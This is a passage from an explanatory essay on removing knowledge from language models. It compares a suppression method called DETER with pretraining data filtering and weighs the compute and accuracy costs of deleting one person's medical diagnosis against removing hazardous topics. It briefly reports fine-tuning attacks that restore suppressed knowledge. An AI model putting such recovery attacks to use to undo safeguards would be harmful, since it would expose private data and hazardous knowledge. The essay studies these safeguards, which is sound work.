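For the larger model, DETER made recovery take about 20 times as much training. Even so, 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the model's original training data. Every method failed during the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. Part of the quick recovery may come from the model adapting to the style of research papers, which would lower its loss without teaching it much medicine.

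DETER also supports Rosati and colleagues' general point. The model trained only on the filtered corpus never processed the removed documents, yet it recovered 20 times faster than DETER's model, which was trained against some of them. This suggests that recovery time doesn't measure absence, because by that measure DETER's model would seem to contain less of the documents than one that never processed them.

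This makes DETER a possible safeguard but a poor reference model. Gradient ascent on Dr Amsel's letter would let the letter influence the weights, so the influence claim would be false. An unusually low probability of multiple sclerosis for Feld could also reveal the deletion.

The evidence comes from one subject and from models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, each pretrained only once. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression for the largest model, so they didn't measure the growth in resistance with size under a single fixed recipe. They didn't vary the accuracy of the classifier. The model learns normally from any medical document the classifier misses, and DETER trains the model against any useful document the classifier wrongly selects for suppression.

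### One private fact or a whole topic

Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The amount of computation is nearly the same whether the developer has deleted eight documents or 8% of the corpus. The two cases differ in when the developer does the training and in what else is lost.

A developer who filters out a hazardous topic before first training a model doesn't have to pay for an extra training run. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. Deciding what counts as hazardous also costs money. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and questions. The biggest drawback may be that filtering also removes harmless science.

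Feld's request would probably arrive after training. Finding and deleting the obvious documents takes little work, and losing eight documents wouldn't make the model noticeably worse at anything else. But honouring her request on its own would take a whole new training run. If 1,000 people's requests share that run, each accounts for a thousandth of the compute, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Sharing would mean that Feld has to wait for the next run while people go on using the old model.

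Removing a single fact also requires a more accurate filter than removing a broad topic. If a filter misses 2% of the documents on a broad topic, the model may still learn little of it, because the remaining documents cover only parts. But if it misses one of the five documents that state Feld's diagnosis, the model may learn the whole diagnosis. In the earlier illustration, one remaining document gave it a 60% chance of doing so. The same is true of any dangerous fact that fits in a sentence.

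Checking the result is also harder. WMDP's biology test averages over about a thousand questions, so a single new model gives a fairly precise score. Feld's case involves only one fact, which a new model either learned or didn't, so one run isn't enough to estimate how often training on the filtered corpus would produce a model that reveals her illness. Even ten runs without a leak, which would take ten times the compute, would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 26%.
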